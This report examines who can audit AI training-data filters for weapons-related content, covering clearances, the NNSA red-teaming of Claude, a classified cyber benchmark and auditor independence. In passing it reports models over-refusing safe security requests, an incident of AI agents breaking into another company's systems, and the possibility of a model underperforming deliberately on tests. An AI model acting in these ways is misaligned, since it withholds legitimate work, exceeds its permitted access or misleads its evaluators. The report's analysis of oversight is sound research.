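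Each person who will see classified material then needs a personal clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether the person is eligible. The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the same committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Sponsors presumably don't put forward people they expect to fail, so the figure is a poor guide to how a random machine-learning researcher would do. But it does suggest that finding a sponsor and waiting are bigger obstacles than the decision itself.

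The regulations in the eCFR define an authorised person as someone who is eligible, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. A cleared auditor checking a nuclear filter could therefore see only the classified information that the task required. The sponsor has to guess which secrets the audit will need before anyone knows what the filter missed.

An agency can grant access directly to an individual, so a government institute could bring in an outside physicist without clearing the physicist's employer. The Energy Department also issues permits for private access to some Restricted Data, but these are for civil uses of nuclear energy and would not help with weapon designs.

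A contractor may not use its facility clearance in advertising, so an audit firm couldn't put "cleared by the US government" on its website.

### Which clearance an auditor would need

The US classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage a leak would do. Most agencies issue clearances at those levels, but the Energy Department has its own two, Q and L. A Q clearance requires the same investigation as Top Secret and allows access to Restricted Data at every level. An L clearance requires only the lighter investigation used for Secret, but covers Restricted Data only up to Confidential. Someone judging whether a document reveals a weapon design would need a Q clearance.

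In Britain the two main levels are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC is for people who regularly work with Secret material, and it permits occasional supervised access to Top Secret material. It requires checks of criminal records, credit history and the files of MI5, the domestic security service. DV is for frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material and adds a long personal interview, a closer look at finances, and conversations with people who know the applicant. Applicants for either level also need a sponsor. The government normally expects five years' residence in Britain for SC and ten for DV, but it can make exceptions, and many posts do not require British citizenship.

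A British clearance does not by itself give an auditor access to American classified files. The two governments exchange nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but a private auditor cannot invoke it. A British audit group that wanted a US facility clearance would have to set up an American organisation and then pass the foreign-ownership check. Individual foreigners can get access only through a limited access authorisation, which agencies rarely grant. It covers information only up to Secret and excludes Restricted Data.

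### How long it takes

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most background investigations. Its latest figures for defence contractors, as reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs, are 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. The investigation takes 97 days of the Top Secret total, and the decision that follows takes 126, more than half.

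Other official figures are lower, mainly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, gives such figures for the whole executive branch. The table's figures for the investigation stage alone come from the council's next report, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026).

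| Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, all cases | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole executive branch, fastest 90%, late 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90% | 60 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| Energy Department contractors, fastest 90%, monthly averages in 2025 | under 200 days | about 110 days at most | Information Security Oversight Office |

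The top row is the best guide for planning an audit because it includes everyone. The slowest tenth probably contains many people with foreign relatives, foreign jobs or years spent abroad, who are common in AI research. The numbers may not be fully reliable, as GAO has recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start checking the reliability of the clearance data it gets from agencies.

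None of these figures includes the facility clearance. The job-board post quotes DCSA as saying it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables" for that step. An auditor that wants its own secure rooms may wait even longer. Industry representatives told the committee in March 2026 that approvals were taking 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at one accrediting organisation. Congress has created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities rent classified computing from a provider instead of building it, which should help those that don't need to store classified paper documents.

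A developer will rarely hold a model back for eight months while its auditor gets cleared, so in practice the auditor would need to have a clearance already from other government work. This favours defence contractors and former officials over people who know how language models are trained.

### What a clearance certifies

A clearance is a prediction that someone will keep secrets. Adjudicators look for signs that a person might be disloyal, careless or open to blackmail, such as unpaid debts, close ties to a foreign government, or lies on the questionnaire. They don't assess whether the applicant understands virology, can read a chemical synthesis, or knows how a filter's threshold affects what a model learns. An accountant with a Top Secret clearance couldn't judge what a biology filter missed, but an uncleared virologist might do it well. Very few people have both a clearance and the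 relevant technical knowledge.

A clearance also does not show that the auditor is independent of the developer. A cleared reviewer may own shares in the developer or hope to work there.

A clearance predicts fairly well, but not perfectly, whether its holder will protect classified information. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and recorded 815 security violations at them in the 2025 fiscal year. In each case, someone broke the rules in a way that could reasonably have led to the loss of classified information, for example by putting it on an ordinary computer. That is about one documented violation for every 15 facilities in a year. DCSA also recorded over 1,000 open weaknesses that someone could exploit.

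A developer might still prefer cleared auditors for unclassified material, because someone the government trusts with bomb designs can probably be trusted with sensitive biology papers. A clearance is some evidence of trustworthiness, but the legal penalties that back it up protect classified information. If a cleared auditor leaks a developer's unclassified list of missed documents, the auditor has probably broken a contract and may lose the clearance, but most of those penalties would not apply.

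### The nuclear agency and Claude

The best precedent for using cleared reviewers on a private company's AI comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models (probing them for dangerous answers) in a Top Secret environment. They could base questions on real weapon designs and recognise answers accurate enough to be dangerous, which Anthropic's staff could not have done reliably.

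NNSA then had to give Anthropic useful guidance without revealing the secrets behind it. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's staff could work from it without clearances. They used it to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations with Claude.

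NNSA could not share classified examples for testing the classifier, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of them, some concerning and some benign, from example prompts that NNSA supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

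In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Those three numbers are enough to work out the mix of prompts, which Anthropic's account doesn't give:

- 100 − 96.2 = 3.8% of all labels were wrong, and every error was a missed harmful prompt
- 100 − 94.8 = 5.2% of the harmful prompts were missed
- 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful

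If there were, say, 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. Finding no false alarms among 80 is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of 3 or 4%. Nearly all conversations in real use are harmless, so even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The 96% figure also depends on the test's mix of harmful and benign prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 27% on this test and close to 100% on real traffic.

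The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A model then summarised several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier performs well on real traffic, but it gives no rates for that traffic, and catching a few red-teamers who send such prompts is an easy test.

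Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection. If the version of Claude that NNSA tested had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to produce any does not show that the agency asked the right questions. The resulting indicators might then rest on little more than common nuclear knowledge. This objection is hard to assess from outside because the questions and answers are secret. It has some force, but NNSA's staff already knew what information is dangerous, and they mainly learned from the red-teaming how it might come up in conversation.

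### Would the same method work on a training corpus?

The NNSA classifier screens conversations between users and the model. It is unrelated to what Anthropic removed from its training data, and a developer could run it on a model trained on every nuclear document on the web.

Part of the method would also work for training data. A cleared agency could write an unclassified list of signs that a document is worth removing, and the developer or an auditor could search the retained corpus for them. Nobody outside the agency would need a clearance. Users' privacy would be less of a problem, since most of a training corpus is public web text.

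The list itself would need rewriting, because a document mostly doesn't show what someone is trying to do, as a conversation does. A physics student and a bomb-maker may ask quite different questions about the same textbook chapter, but the filter must classify the chapter itself. False alarms would also be a bigger problem. The main stage of pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* started from about 410 million documents. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about four million harmless ones, which someone would have to sort through or accept losing.

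Checking the results is the hardest part to copy. Invented test prompts worked for NNSA because a label on an invented prompt reveals very little. If the agency labelled real web pages, it would tell the developer which public pages contain accurate weapons information. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm that. Invented documents would avoid this problem, but in Anthropic's filtering experiment, the classifier that scored best on invented documents failed on real pages.

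As a compromise, the agency could label a large batch of real pages in private and return only one overall figure, such as the share of dangerous pages that the filter caught. If the batch were large enough, the figure would reveal little about any one page. The developer would learn how well its filter worked but not how to fix it, and the public would have to trust the agency's figure.

### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

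For cyber abilities, the US government has gone further and made the test itself secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are above a certain threshold and become "covered frontier models".

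The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

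The order concerns finished or nearly finished models. It does not require anyone to open a training corpus, and it does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies taking part may face more probing questions about training data, among other things. A government reviewer who finds that a model is surprisingly good at hacking would want to know what it was trained on. The same analysis warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

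There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on published test questions. But Hickok objects that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a classified score can go only to cleared people unless someone declassifies it, so even the people who built a model may not learn how it scored.

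The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. Three agencies develop the benchmark together, and the determination that the order reserves for the NSA director could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. But under any of these readings, the other officials are only consulted, and nobody outside the government checks the work.

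The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

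This would be a cheap improvement, since nobody would need to build a new cleared organisation, but it would only partly solve the independence problem. The centres are independent of AI companies, but the Federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies running the benchmark as an advantage, and an assessor that depends on Pentagon contracts may be slow to tell a Pentagon agency that its benchmark is wrong. The centres could catch technical errors, but they are less likely to challenge a decision that officials want to make for other reasons.

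It is hard to tell how much of the order is in force. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question matters a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's disclaimer.

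Thirty days is too short to get a clearance, so any outsider the government wanted to involve would have to be cleared already.

### Weighing the costs

The delay is the easiest drawback to measure and perhaps the least serious, because an organisation that expects to do many audits can get its staff cleared once. The loss of foreign experts is worse. Many of the people best able to judge a filter are not US citizens, and the limited authorisation open to some of them excludes Restricted Data and Top Secret. This may be tolerable for a nuclear audit, since the weapons laboratories already employ cleared specialists. In biology it would not be justified, because requiring clearances would exclude French or Indian virologists, for example, to protect papers that are already public.

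A less visible drawback is that the auditor depends on the sponsor, who defines the task, decides what the auditor needs to know and can end the contract. DCSA, a Pentagon agency, handles an estimated 90 to 95% of the federal government's classified contracts, according to GAO. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so one department could end up vetting the auditor, running the benchmark and deciding what the auditor may say about it. That department isn't always on good terms with the companies concerned. Hickok quotes a post in which the defence secretary says it had kicked Anthropic "out of our building". Clearances can also become political, and an auditor whose livelihood depends on one has a reason not to annoy the people who can revoke it. Committee minutes from the Information Security Oversight Office record complaints that industry had received no guidance on executive orders removing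 clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

Finally, using classified information can limit what an auditor may report. If an auditor relies on a secret document to conclude that a filter missed something important, the conclusion may itself be classified. The auditor then cannot publish it or, in some cases, tell the developer, which can worsen already difficult disputes over publication. The duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. Others can correct an uncleared auditor's published mistakes, but a cleared auditor may be unable to explain the basis for a correct finding.

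These drawbacks have to be weighed against the knowledge that only cleared people have, which is more useful in some fields than others. In nuclear weapons it is often decisive, because only someone who knows the real design can tell whether a page describes it or merely sounds as if it does. In cyber, the government knows which flaws it has kept secret and how its classified benchmark rates a model, but outsiders can already measure hacking ability fairly well with public tests. In biology and chemistry, cleared reviewers may know about old state weapons programmes or what particular terrorist groups have tried to obtain, which could help to decide which topics a filter should cover. That knowledge adds little when they judge an ordinary published paper, which requires scientific training and laboratory experience.

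The NNSA project limited most of these burdens by relying on people who already had clearances. Government specialists did the classified work and passed on a list that others could use, so the company's staff did not need clearances. A private auditor could also work from such a list if the agency agreed to share it, but could not check whether the list was any good.

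## Who knows enough to judge whether a text is dangerous?

An auditor with every necessary permission still has to decide which of the removed or missed documents could help an attacker. How alarming a document sounds is a poor guide. A newspaper report on a chemical attack may contain nothing usable, while a technical article that never mentions weapons may explain how to get past the point where most attempts fail.

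A good reviewer knows the public literature, because a page that repeats a standard textbook adds little to what an attacker could already find. The reviewer must also know which step in making a weapon usually stops people, since one sentence about that step may matter more than ten pages about the easier ones. A model also learns from the whole corpus, so it may combine a page with others that the reviewer has never seen.

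*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) turns similar questions into a procedure for scoring AI models' answers to dangerous science questions. One scale, "executability", measures whether someone could carry out the instructions. A language model lists ten things a usable answer would need and marks some as "blockers". An answer that fails any blocker scores low, however complete the rest is. The other scale, "net-new risk", measures how much the answer adds to public knowledge. The language model picks out up to ten technical claims, searches for each one, and estimates how hard it would be to find and to combine with the others. An answer made up entirely of public claims can still score high if it is the first to combine them into a workable plan.

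Web documents are harder to judge than answers, which can be assessed on their own. A page that lacks the crucial step may still be dangerous if another page in the corpus supplies it, and nobody can check every combination of several hundred million documents. A reviewer can at least check whether each page supplies a step that is hard to find elsewhere, but only someone who already knows the hard steps can do this.

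### Biology, chemistry and cyber

In biology, written instructions leave out a lot that people learn only at the laboratory bench, so a reviewer who has never done the work may overestimate the danger of a published protocol. Expertise is also narrow, and someone who has spent a career on plant viruses may only be able to make an educated guess about bacterial toxins. Official definitions don't help much. The US definition of dual-use research of concern, which appears in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, covers work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge that others could misuse with "no, or only minor, modification". To apply either phrase, the reviewer has to make a forecast, and nobody can responsibly run the experiment that would test it.

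Chemical instructions usually transfer better between laboratories because pure chemicals vary less than living things, so the text itself matters more. The reviewer should know which materials a stranger could buy and what tends to go wrong with larger quantities, and an industrial chemist may know this better than a professor. Official control lists are more useful here. Li and colleagues extracted 1,548 controlled substances from several of them, covering biology and drugs as well as chemistry. But a reviewer can learn from a list only that a substance matters, and most pages about a controlled substance are about medicine, industry or history.

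In cyber, reviewers can test their judgement, because attacking an isolated computer hurts nobody. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, did roughly this with 430 tasks built on known software flaws. Security researchers often publish a "proof of concept", a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Three security experts rated how close a correct demonstration for each task would come to a working attack:

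- Level 1 shows only that someone can trigger the flaw.
- Level 2 gives the attacker some control, but too little to do damage with.
- Level 3 gives a strong, reusable capability that still needs work.
- Level 4 is a working attack, or nearly one.

The severity of the flaw does not determine the rating, because even a very serious flaw can have a harmless demonstration. The document's own label does not determine it either, because public collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently. An auditor who searched a corpus for either term would find documents at all four levels.

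Saebo and colleagues then asked two AI models to build working attacks, with and without a demonstration to start from. At level 4, the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 of 27 to 26, and the other's from 21 to 26. This is unsurprising, because a level 4 demonstration is almost an attack already. Level 3 is a better test of the experts' judgement. At that level, one model improved from 11 of 24 to 18, but the other only from 14 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. At both levels, both models also used far fewer tokens with a demonstration. The ratings therefore reflect some real help to an attacker. But the models often succeeded without a demonstration, so a capable model no longer needed some of the help that the experts considered dangerous. A cyber reviewer has to keep up with what models can do as well as with which flaws people have fixed.

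### How often experts agree

If two qualified people disagree about whether a document is dangerous, the audit's count of misses depends on which of them the auditor hired. Both groups of researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

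| What three experts rated | Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How close a demonstration comes to a working attack | 0.615 | Saebo and colleagues |
| How harmful a model's answer is overall | 0.568 | Li and colleagues |
| Whether someone could carry out the answer | 0.811 | Li and colleagues |
| How much the answer adds to public knowledge | 0.768 | Li and colleagues |

Raters agreed least on overall harm, which an auditor would most naturally ask about. Li and colleagues think their raters had enough expertise but weighed the two components differently. One expert may worry most about a detailed plan for something minor, and another about a vague plan for something terrible. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an audit should use narrow questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Narrow questions may improve agreement less than these results suggest, though, because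 the raters had detailed instructions for them and reviewed one another's work, which may have drawn their scores together. The raters were also doctoral candidates, and a panel of senior specialists with firmer opinions might agree less.

The security experts in *CyberDualEval* had more than five years' experience on average. Any two of them gave exactly the same rating 52.5% of the time. They were on the same side of the line between safe (levels 1 and 2) and risky (levels 3 and 4) 82.4% of the time, so they disagreed about that more than once in six. If each expert is equally likely to be wrong and their mistakes are independent, a little arithmetic gives the error rate:

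- two experts who are each wrong 10% of the time will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, close to the observed 17.6%
- a majority of three such experts will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 3% of cases

A panel of three could do much better than one reviewer, but the gain will be smaller in practice because experts with similar training tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

Most documents in a training corpus are easier to judge than these demonstrations, which Saebo and colleagues chose because they lie near the boundary. But when real misses are rare, even a reviewer with a low error rate can raise more false alarms than there are misses to find. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a real miss, and a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. In a sample of 100,000, the reviewer will find at most 10 real misses and raise about 100 false alarms, so the first count could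 be about eleven times the true number.

A panel could correct this by reviewing the 110 flagged documents again. Li and colleagues' raters needed an average of 1.47 hours per answer, and at that pace one expert would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks. The first pass would take longer. At half a minute per document, 100,000 documents would take over 800 hours, and few virologists would want to spend five months reading web pages unrelated to their field.

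### How well AI judges match the experts

AI models could do much of the first pass if their judgement were good enough. Li and colleagues compared several models' scores with their experts' using quadratic weighted kappa, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. When they asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only for a score, it reached 0.548 on executability and 0.397 on how much the answer added to public knowledge. When the same model worked through the checklist and searches, it reached 0.764 and 0.722. The human experts scored 0.820 and 0.775 against one another.

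That is close to human performance, although the comparison may slightly overstate the model's ability. If the researchers compared it with the experts' combined verdict, it had an easier task than matching any one expert. The result applies only to answers to direct questions. Given Anthropic's experience with invented documents, an auditor should test any AI judge on real web pages before relying on it.

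The refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded are less encouraging. Five of the seven closed models they tested refused every risky request, but those five also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Refusals reflect company policy as well as the model's judgement, so this isn't a clean test of whether the models can tell risky requests from safe ones. Still, an auditor could get an inflated count of misses from a model that treats everything about hacking as dangerous.

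Disagreement between AI models may help auditors identify the documents on which experts are least reliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which concerns ordinary text labelling unrelated to weapons, reports that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided the models. If the same holds for hazardous text, an auditor could give one expert the documents on which several models agree and save the panel for the rest.

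### What the EU Code of Practice requires of evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice contains the most detailed official statement of who is qualified to assess AI risks. Developers can sign the code voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and neither Meta nor Moonshot AI is on the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may also shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

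The Code's rules on expertise are about evaluating models, and none of them sets a qualification for someone who audits training data. The text of the safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It gives three indications that someone has such expertise, any one of which is enough:

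- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These are only indicative, and they apply to a developer's own staff as well as to outsiders. The chapter has a separate, firmer test for independent external evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security protocols. They must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they will see, and they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The text does not explain whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator with many clients would probably pass,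 but presumably not one that earns most of its income from a single developer.

The Code does not require a security clearance. The closest it comes is a background check on employees and contractors who could get access to a model's unreleased parameters. This is no loss in biology, but in the nuclear field someone could meet all the Code's criteria and still lack the classified knowledge the job requires.

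A developer may also go without an external evaluation if it searches early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exemption is generous, because a developer that offers low pay or unattractive terms is more likely to find nobody. But without an exemption, the few organisations able to evaluate biological risks could hold up a release by declining the work.

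These tests would select for the wrong experience in a data audit. Running model evaluations teaches people to get the best performance out of a model, whereas an auditor of a filter needs to sample a huge corpus properly and judge what turns up. A statistician and a virologist could make a good team without either having evaluated a model. The Code does include "relevant training data" among the information that evaluators should get where appropriate, so a model evaluator could end up reading some of the same documents. The Code also mentions reporting how far human annotators agreed with one another as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. That provision would apply directly to data audits, because a miss rate would be hard to interpret without that figure.

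### Building a team from several organisations

No single organisation is likely to employ a virologist, a synthetic chemist, a weapons physicist, a hacker and a specialist in language-model training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends subcontracting or consortia where an auditor lacks the necessary range of expertise. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably get some of this work.

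They list AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the fields that auditors need to cover. Biology and chemistry are not on that list, so subcontractors would supply most of the relevant knowledge for a filter audit. A lead auditor would also have to take responsibility for the final opinion. The lead auditor might not understand a virologist's reasons for clearing a document, but could check that two virologists had read it independently and that the sample was random. The narrow questions that Li and colleagues used would make this supervision easier, because a lead auditor can see where two reviewers differ.

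Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialities. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee it, with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. An endorsement in biology could be worth having if candidates earned it by rating documents that a panel had already judged. A certificate based on degrees and years of service would show much less, because experienced security experts often disagreed in *CyberDualEval*.

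To prevent conflicts of interest, auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period when moving between a developer and an audit organisation. Brundage and colleagues also call for exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

These rules would shrink an already small field. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, which had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The spouse of one of the lead outside investigators has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR takes no funding from the leading developers, and it told Curi that the board appointment came after the investigation ended.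 These ties don't show that the investigation was biased, but some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former developers are well suited to the work.

It is easier to find auditors who are both independent and expert for reading documents than for testing models. Few people outside the leading developers know how to get the most out of an advanced model, but most biologists and chemists have never worked for an AI company. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would therefore exclude some of a filter audit's machine-learning staff but hardly any of its scientists.

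### How many people are needed

Nobody seems to have published how many people could do this work, how many organisations run biological evaluations, or how much of those organisations' income comes from developers. The evidence of a shortage is mostly reports from people in the field. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. By that standard, an audit of a filter would also need someone who has built one for a large corpus, and few such people work outside the developers.

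Demand for auditors is about to rise because of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made to the Trump administration. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the original agreement of September 2026 as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits among its four points. That agreement set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is still no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have publicly named an auditor.

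The Accord may create little demand for biologists. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The internal controls described in the statement are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could probably meet the deadline by hiring a cybersecurity firm that never looks at training data.

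If the six companies did want their filters checked, they would need 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 specialists, assuming three reviewers in each of four fields (biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber) and nobody working for two companies. That is tiny compared with the number of virologists or security researchers in the world. The nuclear reviewers would be the hardest to find, because they need clearances. In the other fields, the difficulty is more likely to be finding competent people who are willing to read thousands of documents, can do so securely, and have some idea of what a model might learn from them. Training could fix part of this within months, because teaching a virologist how a filter works takes far less time than training a new virologist.

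A rush to hire could still produce poor audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the Accord. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would benefit from strict entry rules, but the question is fair because six companies have to choose auditors quickly in a field without an agreed standard.

### Government examiners or private specialists

Government examiners do not depend on developers for income, and their employer can keep a specialist team together between audits. An institute that examines several developers can also compare them, which an auditor with one client cannot do. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit for such work. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. In the nuclear field,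 governments have nearly all the relevant expertise, so private auditors can hardly compete.

But government examiners depend on politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office. This does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but it would worry a developer in dispute with the administration. The public might worry more about a developer on good terms with it. Foreign developers have another reason to refuse, because they would be showing their training data to another country's government.

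Private auditors can hire across borders and bring in a specialist in one family of toxins for a week, which a civil service would find difficult. Brundage and colleagues favour a private system partly because governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and speed to do all the work themselves. The main drawback is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Familiarity with the company's staff can also compromise auditors. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries about auditors who get a desk and a badge and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays.

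A university scientist who reviews documents for a few weeks a year is less exposed to either pressure, since neither the developer nor the government agency pays most of their salary. Research grants can create similar ties, so the scientist would still have to disclose them. Part-time reviewers get less practice, so a lead auditor would need to test them on documents with known ratings before trusting their verdicts on new ones.

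## Can an audit spread the hazards that filtering is meant to contain?

An audit can spread these hazards. Filtering keeps dangerous text out of a model but leaves it on the web, scattered among billions of harmless pages. An audit gathers some of that text in one place and records experts' judgments about which parts matter, and somebody could leak either the collection or the judgments.

### Data, ideas and attention

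Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a philosophy paper. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the ways in which true information can cause harm, and three of the categories apply to audits:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that helps even without the details. The mere news that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it likelier that someone else will succeed in building one.
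- An attention hazard arises when someone points out which ideas or data matter, even if all of them are already public.

Attention hazards are the main worry in an audit, since most of the text is public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work, and anyone who narrows that search helps the adversary. So the better defenders get at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker, and a competent audit of a filter produces such conclusions.

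Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because people tend to assume that hidden information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An auditor who asked a website to take down a page a filter missed might only draw attention to the page.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, judge a hazard by how much the information adds to public knowledge and how hard it is to find, much as a good document reviewer would. They add that a piece of knowledge is less dangerous when most of the other knowledge needed for a weapon is still missing. They advise caution when the hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

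The danger also depends on the adversary. A state weapons programme probably already knows, or could work out, most of what a leaked set of removed data contains. A less capable attacker might never get past a step that experts consider easy, so publicising even that step is risky if there are many such attackers.

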